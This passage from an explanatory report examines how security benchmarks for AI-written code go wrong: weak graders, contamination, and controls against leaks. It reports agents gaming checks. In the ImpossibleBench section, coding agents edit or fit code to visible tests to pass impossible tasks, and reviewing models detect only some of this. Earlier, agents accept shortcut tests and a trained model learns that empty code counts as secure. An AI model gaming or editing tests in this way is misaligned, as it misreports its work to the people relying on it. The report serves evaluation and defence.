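Fiedler also examines a method called PPI++, which does not borrow error rates. For a security benchmark, people would label a random sample of programs by the model under test, including programs that the grader had passed. The estimate is then

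(share vulnerable in the sample) + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce random error. The hand labels determine the level, and the grader only adjusts for the luck of the sample. In Fiedler's simulations this held up much better than the standard correction when the judge was weak. The drawback is that every new model needs new labels. A strict and a lenient expert, like the two in Lunghi and colleagues' study, would also still arrive at different rates, unless they first agreed on what counts as a vulnerability or tested the disputed programs with an attack.

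## Code fitted to the grader instead of the requirement

A grader's error rates also change when its verdicts influence the code it judges. If developers train a model until CodeQL passes most of its programs, the training rewards code with flaws that CodeQL misses as much as it rewards secure code. The recall measured for CodeQL on the model's earlier code then no longer applies to the code the trained model writes.

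*Grader gaming* means improving a grader's verdict without coming any closer to meeting the requirement. It is easy to confuse with other reasons for a misleading pass. Suppose a security test for the archive program only searches the source code for the line that fixed the flaw in an earlier version. A program containing that line passes, and there are four possible explanations:

- The line appears in a comment by accident, and the test is too weak to notice that the program is still vulnerable.
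- Training has favoured programs with such comments because they passed, or a tool wrote several programs and selected one that passed.
- An agent read the test and added the comment in order to pass, or changed the test itself.
- The model memorised the published fix. The line is working code and the program is secure, but the pass doesn't show that the model can avoid a flaw whose fix it has never seen.

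Only two of the four cases are gaming: training or selection, and deliberate tampering. Training can lead to gaming without any intention to deceive, because it reinforces whatever earns the reward. The grader returns the same verdict in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Accidental pass | Models with no access to the test or its verdicts also pass it with vulnerable code |
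| Training or selection | Scores rise on the grader that guided the process, but much less on an independent one |
| Tampering | Logs or changed files show the agent working on the test, and passes become rarer without access to it |
| Memorised fix | The code closely matches the published fix, and scores fall on rewritten or newer tasks |

### Tests that search for the text of the fix

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns public CVE records into security tasks. For each CVE, the agents set up the vulnerable software and write functional tests, security tests and a fix. Scripts then check that the security test fails before the fix and passes after it.

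The system reported success on 499 of 554 CVEs from 2025, but 187 of those failed when the researchers checked them by hand. In 42 cases the real software was unavailable, for instance because its developers had deleted the repository. Of the other 145 failures, 52 used a mock-up instead of the real software, 51 had a security test that searched the source code instead of running an attack, and 24 left the fix somewhere in the environment. The remaining 18 had other defects.

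A test that searches for the text of the fix satisfies the scripts, because that text is absent before the fix and present after it. Several benchmarks rely on the same comparison of a vulnerable and a fixed version, and the comparison alone can't detect such a test.

Luo and colleagues had told all the agents to avoid mock-ups and tests that search the source code, and had assigned one agent to find and remove them. They traced most of the failures to early decisions. One agent noted "source program too complex", and later agents accepted that reason. The agents had fitted their work to the scripts, but they recorded the shortcuts openly, so they probably did not intend to deceive. A separate AI judge at first wrongly accepted 16 of 70 cases, mainly because it also accepted the earlier agents' reasons. After the researchers told it to ignore those reasons and gave it a detailed checklist,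 it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs.

Other researchers ran into the same problem when they reused the tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from CVE-Factory and 35 from Java applications that security experts prepared. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks, in which an agent writes a function, whole files, or a larger part of the project.

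Five security experts judged CVE-Factory's tests unfit for grading. Many of the tests searched the source for a keyword or an error message, and some never loaded the project. One test passed after someone added a single comment line. Wu, Ge and colleagues don't say how many tests had such defects. They started with 1,177 tasks, far more than the 312 that had survived Luo and colleagues' manual check, so they probably included many that nobody had reviewed by hand.

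### Controls against gaming and leaks

The experts had an AI agent write new tests for the 226 CVEs they had selected, then reviewed and amended the tests. Every security test has to attack the program from outside, for instance through its command line or web interface, and observe the effect. The functional tests use the same interface, so a program that blocks the attack by disabling the interface also loses its functional score. A test that can't run counts as a failure.

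The researchers then checked for tests that read the source code instead of observing behaviour. They pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable code as a comment. This doesn't change the program's behaviour, so it must fail the security tests. The real fix must pass both sets of tests, which shows that the task has a solution. The comment check exposes tests that read comments, but a test that ignores comments may still read the rest of the source instead of observing behaviour, so the experts' review is still necessary.

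Other controls restrict what the agent can see and change. The agent works without network access in a container that holds neither the tests nor the fix. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a separate container. There it rebuilds the project with a fixed script and runs the tests. Anything else the agent changed in its container has no effect on the verdict.

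The researchers also remove leftovers that could reveal the answer, including compiled copies of the missing code, installed copies of the project, its version history, download caches and revealing comments. They then flatten the container's image so that nobody can recover the deleted files from an earlier layer. They do the first clean-up before testing the vulnerable and fixed versions, so if it breaks the build, they drop the vulnerability instead of blaming a model's code.

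A task description can also give away the fix. One AI agent wrote the descriptions without seeing the fix because, in the researchers' experience, a writer who has seen the fix leaks it. A second agent, which did see the fix, looked for clauses that revealed it or required the vulnerable behaviour. The experts then reviewed every clause. On 30 tasks that two experts reviewed independently, they agreed more than 93% of the time.

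| Stage | Vulnerabilities left | Dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial selection | 326 | |
| New tests distinguish the vulnerable from the fixed code | 315 | 11 |
| All three tasks can be built and pass the controls | 267 | 48 |
| Review of the task descriptions | 254 | 13 |
| Final runs with the real fix and with no code added | 247 | 7 |
| Selection for a balance of languages and weakness classes | 150 | 97 |

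Wu, Ge and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 failed the comment control. Each of the seven dropped at the final runs had a task that passed an agent that had written nothing. This happened mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code, so every attack failed.

One remaining source of possible bias is that Qwen3.8-Max, which wrote the tests and descriptions, was also one of the six models the researchers evaluated. They see no sign of an advantage because it ranked in the middle of the six, but that is weak evidence, since it might have ranked lower on tests it hadn't written.

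### Security graders as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The model can therefore learn any mistake the grader makes. Patir and colleagues warn that such training can fail to distinguish refusing a request from writing secure code.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon's static analyzer CodeGuru to reward secure code. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the model learned that producing no code always counts as secure. The researchers therefore gave the full reward only to responses containing code that CodeGuru did not flag. A refusal without code received 0.8, because the model also had to refuse malicious requests, and vulnerable code received nothing. To preserve general ability, they mixed in ordinary programming tasks with functional tests. The security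 tasks had no such tests, so secure code that did not work could still receive the full reward.

The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter version before and after training.

| Benchmark | Grader | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru, as in training | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Functional and security tests, plus CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% |

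The large gain on CodeLMSec shows that the model had learned more than CodeGuru's rules. But CodeLMSec grades code with CodeQL, which is also a static analyzer, and doesn't check whether the code works. On CWEval, which does, the gain was four percentage points. All the published CWEval scores in this comparison are multiples of four, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so the gain is probably one task.

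These benchmarks can diverge widely. SafeCoder, an earlier training method, raised the same base model's CodeLMSec score to 97.9% but lowered its CWEval score from 48% to 20%. PurpCode avoided such a loss. Its scores on two general programming benchmarks also changed by less than three points, one up and one down, so there is little sign that it improved security by breaking code. There is also little evidence that it wrote much more code that both worked and was secure.

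Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyzer with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities, because they considered analyzers too slow and too narrow for this purpose. Their reward model receives a program and the class of weakness the task is likely to elicit, then predicts whether the program has that weakness. Across four test collections, its average recall was 81% and its average precision was 59%, so about four in ten alarms were false.

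The full reward also compares each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the model marks the code correctly and 0 otherwise. Security is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. Length is 1 if the new program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the old one, −0.5 if it has 30% to 50% fewer, and −2 otherwise. Similarity compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1.

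The formula makes empty code a bad strategy. A correctly marked program that appears secure and has the same length and structure as the old one scores 8 points, while a vulnerable program of that length scores 2. An empty program scores −3, assuming a similarity of 0, even though the reward model would find no flaw in it. But length and similarity are only substitutes for functional tests. They reward similarity to the old program, which may not have worked, and can penalise a secure program that needs a different design.

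The researchers used CyberSecEval and CWEval to measure the results independently of the reward model. They report a joint score, which is the average functional score across all tasks, with insecure programs counted as zero. On CyberSecEval, where Meta's pattern-based detector judges security and a language model judges function, the joint score rose by 3.0 to 5.3 points for the three models tested. On CWEval, which runs the code, it rose by 3.9 points for one model and 1.4 for another, and fell by 0.9 for the third. The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it corresponds to a rise from 32.5% to 35.8%, averaged over both benchmarks.

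The researchers also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the length term, the share of secure programs fell by 5.7 points, while the functional score rose slightly. This doesn't show that the model would have drifted towards empty programs without the length term, although the similarity term was still in place and may have prevented it. Without the similarity term, the functional score fell by 5.6 points, but the joint score rose by 0.5.

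### Agents that exploit tests they can see

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents exploit functional tests. It alters the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for instance by expecting the wrong number, and instructs agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. A program that does what the task says must fail the altered tests, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut.

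The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each failure. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing problems in real projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when the researchers altered one expected result and 54% when they added a check that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one altered result, it passed 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

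Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and kept agents from editing the tests, but some agents still fitted their code to them.

Instructions also had a large effect. On a set of puzzles with contradictory tests, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. The loosest told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the shortcuts under that prompt may reflect the contradictory instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

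Tampering can be hard to recognise even with logs. Language models that reviewed the agents' work detected 86–89% of the shortcuts on the puzzles, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

These percentages come from functional tests and models released by 2025, so they can't be applied directly to security graders or current models. The effect of access to the tests is more likely to carry over, since an agent can hardly tailor its code to a test it knows nothing about. CASE-Bench and the Last Secure Code Benchmark hide their tests, don't tell the model that they are testing security, and return no security verdict while the model works. In these benchmarks, weak tests and memorised code are more of a concern than tampering. The risk is greater when a tool returns security verdicts for the model to act on, as PromSec does.

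Unlike the impossible tasks, security tasks usually have an honest solution, so an agent has less reason to look for another way to pass. But a program can often pass a security test just by doing less, so it is hard to predict whether agents would exploit visible security tests more or less often than functional tests.

### Memorised fixes and memorised flaws

Hiding the tests and deleting the version history can't remove what a model learned in training. Many benchmark tasks come from public CVEs, so the training data may contain both the vulnerable code and its fix, an overlap researchers call *contamination*.

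Yu and colleagues checked for memorization on CASE-Bench in three ways. They flagged generated code that was nearly identical to the original vulnerable or fixed code (similarity of at least 0.9). They rewrote 40 tasks so that the code looked different but did the same thing. They also examined the 19 tasks from 2024 or later separately, because models are less likely to have seen those in training.

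Excluding the near-copies left the rankings unchanged. On the rewritten tasks, the joint pass rate differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and results on the newer tasks were consistent with the main results. These checks make it unlikely that word-for-word recall explains the findings, but a model could still have learned the idea behind a fix and applied it to a rewritten task. The rankings are also a weak test because they compare ways of choosing which project code to show the same models, and contamination could raise all the scores about equally. Yu and colleagues therefore say they can't rule it out. However, only 14% of the generated programs were both working and secure, so widespread recall of the fixes is unlikely.

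Luo and colleagues compared each model's success at repairing vulnerabilities published before and after its release. Nearly every model did worse on the later ones. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the models' familiarity with the projects. Qwen3-Coder, for example, took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on the earlier vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the later ones. Memorised fixes for the earlier vulnerabilities could also explain the drop, and the later tasks may have been harder, since the kinds of software and flaws changed over time.

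Reproducing memorized code can also make a model's code less secure. For the Last Secure Code Benchmark, security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six models. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. In one task from the image library libheif, five models handled an empty list safely. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted the check for an empty list, as the original developers had, and its program crashed on malformed images.

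A contaminated benchmark can therefore understate or overstate how securely a model writes new code. The experts' audit can't show which effect is larger, because it covered only failures and so left out every case where a model remembered the fix and passed.

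## How the choice of grader changes conclusions about a model

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models or methods, and a grader's errors might not distort the comparison if they affect every model or method equally. In CASE-Bench, Yu and colleagues graded the same programs with both an analyzer and attacks, which makes it the cleanest test of this idea.

### One set of programs, two rankings

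A model that writes code for a large project needs to see some of the surrounding code. Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods of choosing that code and had six models write programs with each. They then ranked the methods by how secure the programs were, once using the analyzer's results and once using the results of the attacks.

The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.56. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so the graders ordered roughly 17 of them differently.

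Source-sink and ClaudeCode-Ret did better when the code was graded by attacks. Source-sink traces untrusted data to a dangerous operation and retrieves the safeguards along the way, while ClaudeCode-Ret has a coding agent pick the relevant code. CodeGuarder, which adds general security knowledge from vulnerability databases, and ProCC-Multi, in which an algorithm learns which of several searches to use, did better when the code was graded by the analyzer. Yu and colleagues conclude that an analyzer scores code well merely for containing defensive patterns.

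That explanation fits CodeGuarder, but the analyzer's overall pass rates may be enough to explain ProCC-Multi's result. Across the whole experiment, the analyzer passed 73% of the working programs that resisted the attack and 40% of those that did not. The last column of the table applies these two rates to each method's results.

| Method | Working and secure, by attack | Working but exploitable | Expected joint pass rate with the analyzer |
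| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source-sink | 18.1% | 43.1% | 30.5% |
| CodeGuarder | 16.8% | 42.0% | 29.1% |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 16.3% | 47.5% | 30.9% |
| ProCC-Multi | 14.9% | 50.2% | 31.0% |

An analyzer can rank methods in the wrong order even if its error rates are the same for all of them. In the calculation, which assumes equal rates, ProCC-Multi moves from last of the four to first because it produces the most working code and the analyzer counts many of its exploitable programs as safe. CodeGuarder would do badly under equal rates, so its high rank suggests that the analyzer passed an unusually large share of its exploitable programs.

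Many of the 13 methods had nearly the same score, so some of the 17 disagreements are between methods that almost tied. But a team that relied on the analyzer could have picked ProCC-Multi, which produced correct but exploitable code more often than any other method. Although the experiment ranks methods rather than models, the same arithmetic would apply to two models that differ in how much working code they write.

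### The headline figures of 2026

The longest-running survey comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own analyzer scans the result. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection (user input that alters a database command), cross-site scripting, weak cryptography, and log injection (user input that forges log entries).

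Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the July edition, tested 11 new models. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since 2025.

Checkmarx, another security company, paid for a study by Ilya Kabanov. The study reran CyberSecEval and SusVibes on four models, according to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the results and reports that Checkmarx says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

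The table lists these surveys alongside the Last Secure Code Benchmark, on which Wu and colleagues tested six coding agents. Several of those researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six. None of the main prompts asked for secure code.

| Study | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veracode, July | 80 short functions, 11 models | Veracode's analyzer finds no flaw | 56% on average, 68% for the best model |
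| Veracode, October | Short functions, 18 models | Veracode's analyzer finds no flaw | 62% on average, 73% for the best models |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, six agents | Code passes hidden functional tests and resists attacks | 16.4–25.1% (73.6–91.3% functional) |
| Kabanov | 200 tasks, four models | Code works and lacks the intended flaw | 24–36% (83–95% functional) |

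Lagonsin describes Kabanov's range of 24–36% as the share of all answers that work and lack the flaw, while Checkmarx describes it as the share of the *working* code that is secure. If Checkmarx is right, the joint pass rates are between 20% and 34%.

Veracode and Checkmarx both sell tools that find flaws, so they benefit when models appear to write many flaws. That is a reason to look closely at how they chose their measures, though it doesn't make their figures wrong. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Veracode's October post concludes that a mid-tier model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without verification. On a test graded by the same scanner, this result is almost guaranteed, because a developer who fixes everything the scanner flags gets a perfect score.

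### Why the figures cannot be compared

Veracode's test doesn't check whether the code works, but this explains little of the gap shown in the table. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Claude Fable 5's joint pass rate was 25.1%, and dropping the functional requirement would raise it only to 25.3%. Most of the difference must come from the tasks, the models and the way each grader detects flaws.

Wu and colleagues built every task around a flaw that human developers had introduced. When they drew tasks from public CVEs, they also favored CVEs with large fixes in large projects. A rate of 25% on such tasks doesn't show how often ordinary code is safe. Half of Veracode's tasks, by contrast, concern SQL injection and weak cryptography, where a standard safe function often solves the problem.

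The two benchmarks even differ on which flaws models avoid more often. In Veracode's October figures, which Vonk reproduces, models passed 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks and 18% of the cross-site scripting tasks. On the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the joint pass rates were 19.4% for SQL injection and 31.5% for cross-site scripting. Those two rates are based on only 14 vulnerabilities, but the benchmarks' SQL injection results differ by 64 percentage points.

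The graders also make different errors, as the two sets of verdicts on CASE-Bench's programs showed. Kabanov's study combines two kinds of grader, since Meta designed CyberSecEval around a pattern-based detector and SusVibes runs tests. Even tests that run the code vary in what they check. Wu and colleagues inspected a test about deleting a protected file in SALLM, an older Python benchmark. The test checks for the expected error message but not whether the file still exists.

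Researchers can report the same result as very different figures. In conference slides on SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues report that the best agent completed 57% of the tasks correctly and 11.8% both correctly and securely. They also give this as a share of the correct solutions, 79.3% of which were insecure. Tessa and colleagues' "7 to 21 times" figure had a similar problem because it mixed broken code with vulnerable code.

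### The same kind of grader, different tasks

Scores from two benchmarks aren't comparable if their tasks differ, even if both grade code by attacking it. Patir and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini inside Codex, which gave it files, a command line and a development environment. Its joint pass rate was 91.6% on CWEval's short tasks and 41.8% on BaxBench's web applications.

Both benchmarks run functional tests and attacks. The share of programs that worked was 96.6% on CWEval and 58.2% on BaxBench, and the share of working programs that were secure was 94.8% and 71.9%. Most of the gap between the two benchmark scores therefore comes from applications that didn't work. Someone who saw only the CWEval score might think the agent had nearly solved secure coding.

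The choice of tasks can also reverse a conclusion about a safety technique. When Qwen2.5-14B criticised and revised its own code, its joint pass rate fell from 41.2% to 37.0% on CWEval but rose from 3.8% to 7.4% on BaxBench. The drop on CWEval was only five tasks, so it may be chance. Still, a researcher who used only CWEval would have reported a different effect from one who used only BaxBench.

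The Last Secure Code Benchmark keeps more conditions constant because it uses each vulnerability in tasks of three sizes. The table gives the joint pass rates that Wu and colleagues report for each size.

| Agent's model | Function | Whole files | Larger part of the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
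| GLM-5.3 | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fifth when the agent writes a function and first when it writes a larger part of the project. The function scores are close together, so their order is partly chance, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rise is larger than the gaps between them. Its rate also rose, from 23.1% to 42.3%, on the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models wrote working code at every size.

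Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure and so reproduces the old flaw, while an agent with more to write can choose its own design. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, benchmarks made of isolated gap-filling tasks could understate how securely such a model builds a new component.

### One sentence about security

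Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models, adding one sentence to each task to request an implementation that met the functional requirements while being "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table compares the effect of this request with that of general security instructions in other studies.

| Study and benchmark | Model | Change in joint pass rate, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
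| Wu and colleagues, Last Secure Code Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | +21.5 |
| | GLM-5.3 | +16.9 |
| | Qwen3.8-Max | +15.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.1 |
| Patir and colleagues, CWEval | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | +11.8 |
| Patir and colleagues, BaxBench | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | +4.1 |
| Kabanov, repository tasks | Four models | +1 to +8 |
| Yu and colleagues, CASE-Bench | Six models together | +1.3 |

For three of the four models on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the sentence made a bigger difference than the choice of model. Without the sentence, the best of the six models scored only 8.7 points higher than the worst. The sentence barely affected whether the code worked.

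Checkmarx nevertheless lists among its highlights that generic security prompts "add little", and on CASE-Bench a reminder did little except make some programs reject harmless input. The studies differ in models, wording and tasks, so we can't tell which difference matters. One plausible reason for the different results is that Wu and colleagues used recent agents that could build and test their code, and ran them at their highest reasoning setting. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro could also build and test its code and hardly improved.

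A score without a security reminder in the prompt measures what a model does by default, which matters more for people who don't know to ask for secure code. A score with a reminder measures what the model can do when asked, which matters more for a company that puts a security instruction in every prompt. Benchmarks could easily report both. The rerun did not include Claude Fable 5, the leader without a reminder, so these data don't show which model is best with one.

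### "This model is safer than that one"

This claim needs results for both models on the same tasks, with the same prompt and enough tasks to rule out chance. The grader's errors must also not favour either model. Veracode's leaderboard uses the same tasks and prompt for each model, but it has few tasks. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that GPT-5.5 led in July with 68%, ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 with 62%.

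On 80 tasks, six percentage points is about five tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of such work, a score of 68% would have a margin of error of about ten points. The July report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, puts six of the 11 models between 50% and 53%, a range of two or three tasks.

The October record is also a smaller improvement than Veracode suggests. Veracode says that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol reached 73%, breaking the previous high of 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on its 80-task test, where one percentage point is less than one task.

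The Last Secure Code Benchmark is larger and uses attacks, but its two leaders are practically tied. Claude Fable 5 passed both sets of tests on 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 111. But GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead on the security tests alone (25.8% against 25.3%) and on the share of working programs that were secure (27.7% against 27.6%). The 39-task gap between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K3, the lowest scorer, is probably real, although each agent attempted each task only once and every vulnerability appears three times.

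Among programs that worked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and Qwen3.8-Max's were secure about equally often, at 24.5% and 24.6%. Both scored 24.7% on the 271 tasks for which all six models wrote working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to write less secure code when the models are compared by joint pass rate, the share of programs that both work and are secure, but its rate is lower (18.0% against 22.0%) because fewer of its programs work.

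The ranking also depends on the language. On the Java tasks, Claude Fable 5 had a joint pass rate of 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16%. On the Python tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol led 38% to 24%. The tasks cover only 35 Java and 22 Python vulnerabilities, and the largest gaps, if picked out after seeing the results, will partly reflect chance. But a benchmark that tested only Python, as many do, would have shown GPT-5.6 Sol clearly ahead, even though the two models tie on the full set.

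A claim comparing two models is therefore easier to defend if it specifies the kind of work it covers. Checking both models' code by hand or with a second grader could also show whether the first grader is biased towards one of them.

### "Models are not improving"

In spring, Veracode wrote that the security pass rate had stayed at about 55% through two years of new models, while the share of code with correct syntax had risen to over 95%. To support a claim about progress, researchers need to give successive models the same tasks and use a grader that stays equally accurate as coding styles change. Veracode's fixed tasks are a strength, but its averaging and its analyzer are weak points.

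Each average covers only the models in that round, and their number grew from 11 in July to 18 in October. As Vonk points out, the average can rise because stronger models were added. Vonk also found that the October average of 62% doesn't match the breakdowns, which average 50.4% across the four weaknesses and 52.9% across the four languages. Cross-site scripting was the only weakness with a clear gain, and its three-point rise adds less than one point to an average that weights the four weaknesses equally.

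Vonk suggests that the mismatch may come from unequal numbers of tasks. But in the design Veracode described in spring, every combination of language and weakness has five tasks, so all three averages would agree if they covered the same models. The spring figures have the same problem, with an overall rate of 55% but averages of 49% across weaknesses and 51.5% across languages. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models. Until Veracode explains the mismatch, we can't tell from the breakdowns where the six-point gain came from.

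The analyzer could also hide progress. Log injection has stayed at around 12% in every round. Veracode attributes this to models failing to follow user input through a program. But newer models may be cleaning the input in ways the analyzer doesn't recognise, so it keeps flagging their code. The published rates fit both explanations, and attacking a sample of the flagged programs could help distinguish them.

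Whether models are improving also depends on the measure. Suppose an old model writes working code on 50% of tasks and a new one on 90%, and 30% of the working code is secure in both cases. The joint pass rate, which counts code that both works and is secure, rises from 15% to 27%. But 70% of the working code is still vulnerable, and the share of tasks that produce working but vulnerable code rises from 35% to 63%.

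Kabanov's comparison may have a similar problem. According to Lagonsin, the share of working answers rose from 44–61% for an earlier generation of models to 83–95%, while security didn't keep pace. The comparison over time relies on CyberSecEval, whose detector missed most of the benchmark's own vulnerable samples when Peng and colleagues reran it. If Kabanov used the same detector, it would be a poor way to measure progress.

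The current evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that Veracode's average was nearly flat until mid-2026 and then rose. To show whether secure coding itself had stalled, researchers would need to attack the code that successive versions of the same models write for a fixed set of tasks. The Last Secure Code Benchmark could do this in future, but its published results cover only one generation of models.

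### "This code can be shipped"

This claim is about one program, so a benchmark score, which averages over many programs, gives at most a starting estimate, and only if the benchmark's tasks resemble the work. Veracode chose tasks that a model can complete either securely or insecurely, while many ordinary functions offer no such opportunity for a flaw. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, nevertheless generalized to AI-written code as a whole, writing that AI "still ships a security hole in nearly half of it".

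A large application contains many risky functions. If it had ten, and each independently had a 62% chance of being secure, all ten would be secure less than 1% of the time. Real flaws aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a pass rate for single functions can still greatly overstate how often a whole application is safe.

To decide whether to use a particular program, a developer needs functional tests, attacks aimed at the weaknesses that matter for that use, and some way to examine code that the attacks don't reach.

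The agent's own tests are no substitute for running attacks against its code. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports archives of configuration files. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But all four attacks on the service succeeded, because it read the files with a setting that let their contents create arbitrary objects on the server. Wu and colleagues note that the agent's checks covered well-formed input but no hostile input.

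Developers also have to say what the program must not do. One task came from LocalAI, an application that runs AI models and can fetch files from an address the user supplies. The original fix lets the application read local files only from its models folder. The specification didn't mention this limit, and all six agents wrote code that would read files elsewhere on the server. Across the benchmark, agents wrote secure, working code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, but in only 2.4% of attempts at tasks where the program had to refuse certain destinations and 0.7% where it had to withhold information. Even with the security reminder, the last two rates were still among the lowest.

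More thorough procedures help but leave many flaws. Lagonsin reports that when Kabanov required models to first write a threat model, a description of what an attacker might try, 43–49% of the answers were secure and working. Adding a separate security review raised this to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computation as generating the code alone. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its code omitted it, so a reviewer who read only the plan would have approved a vulnerable program.
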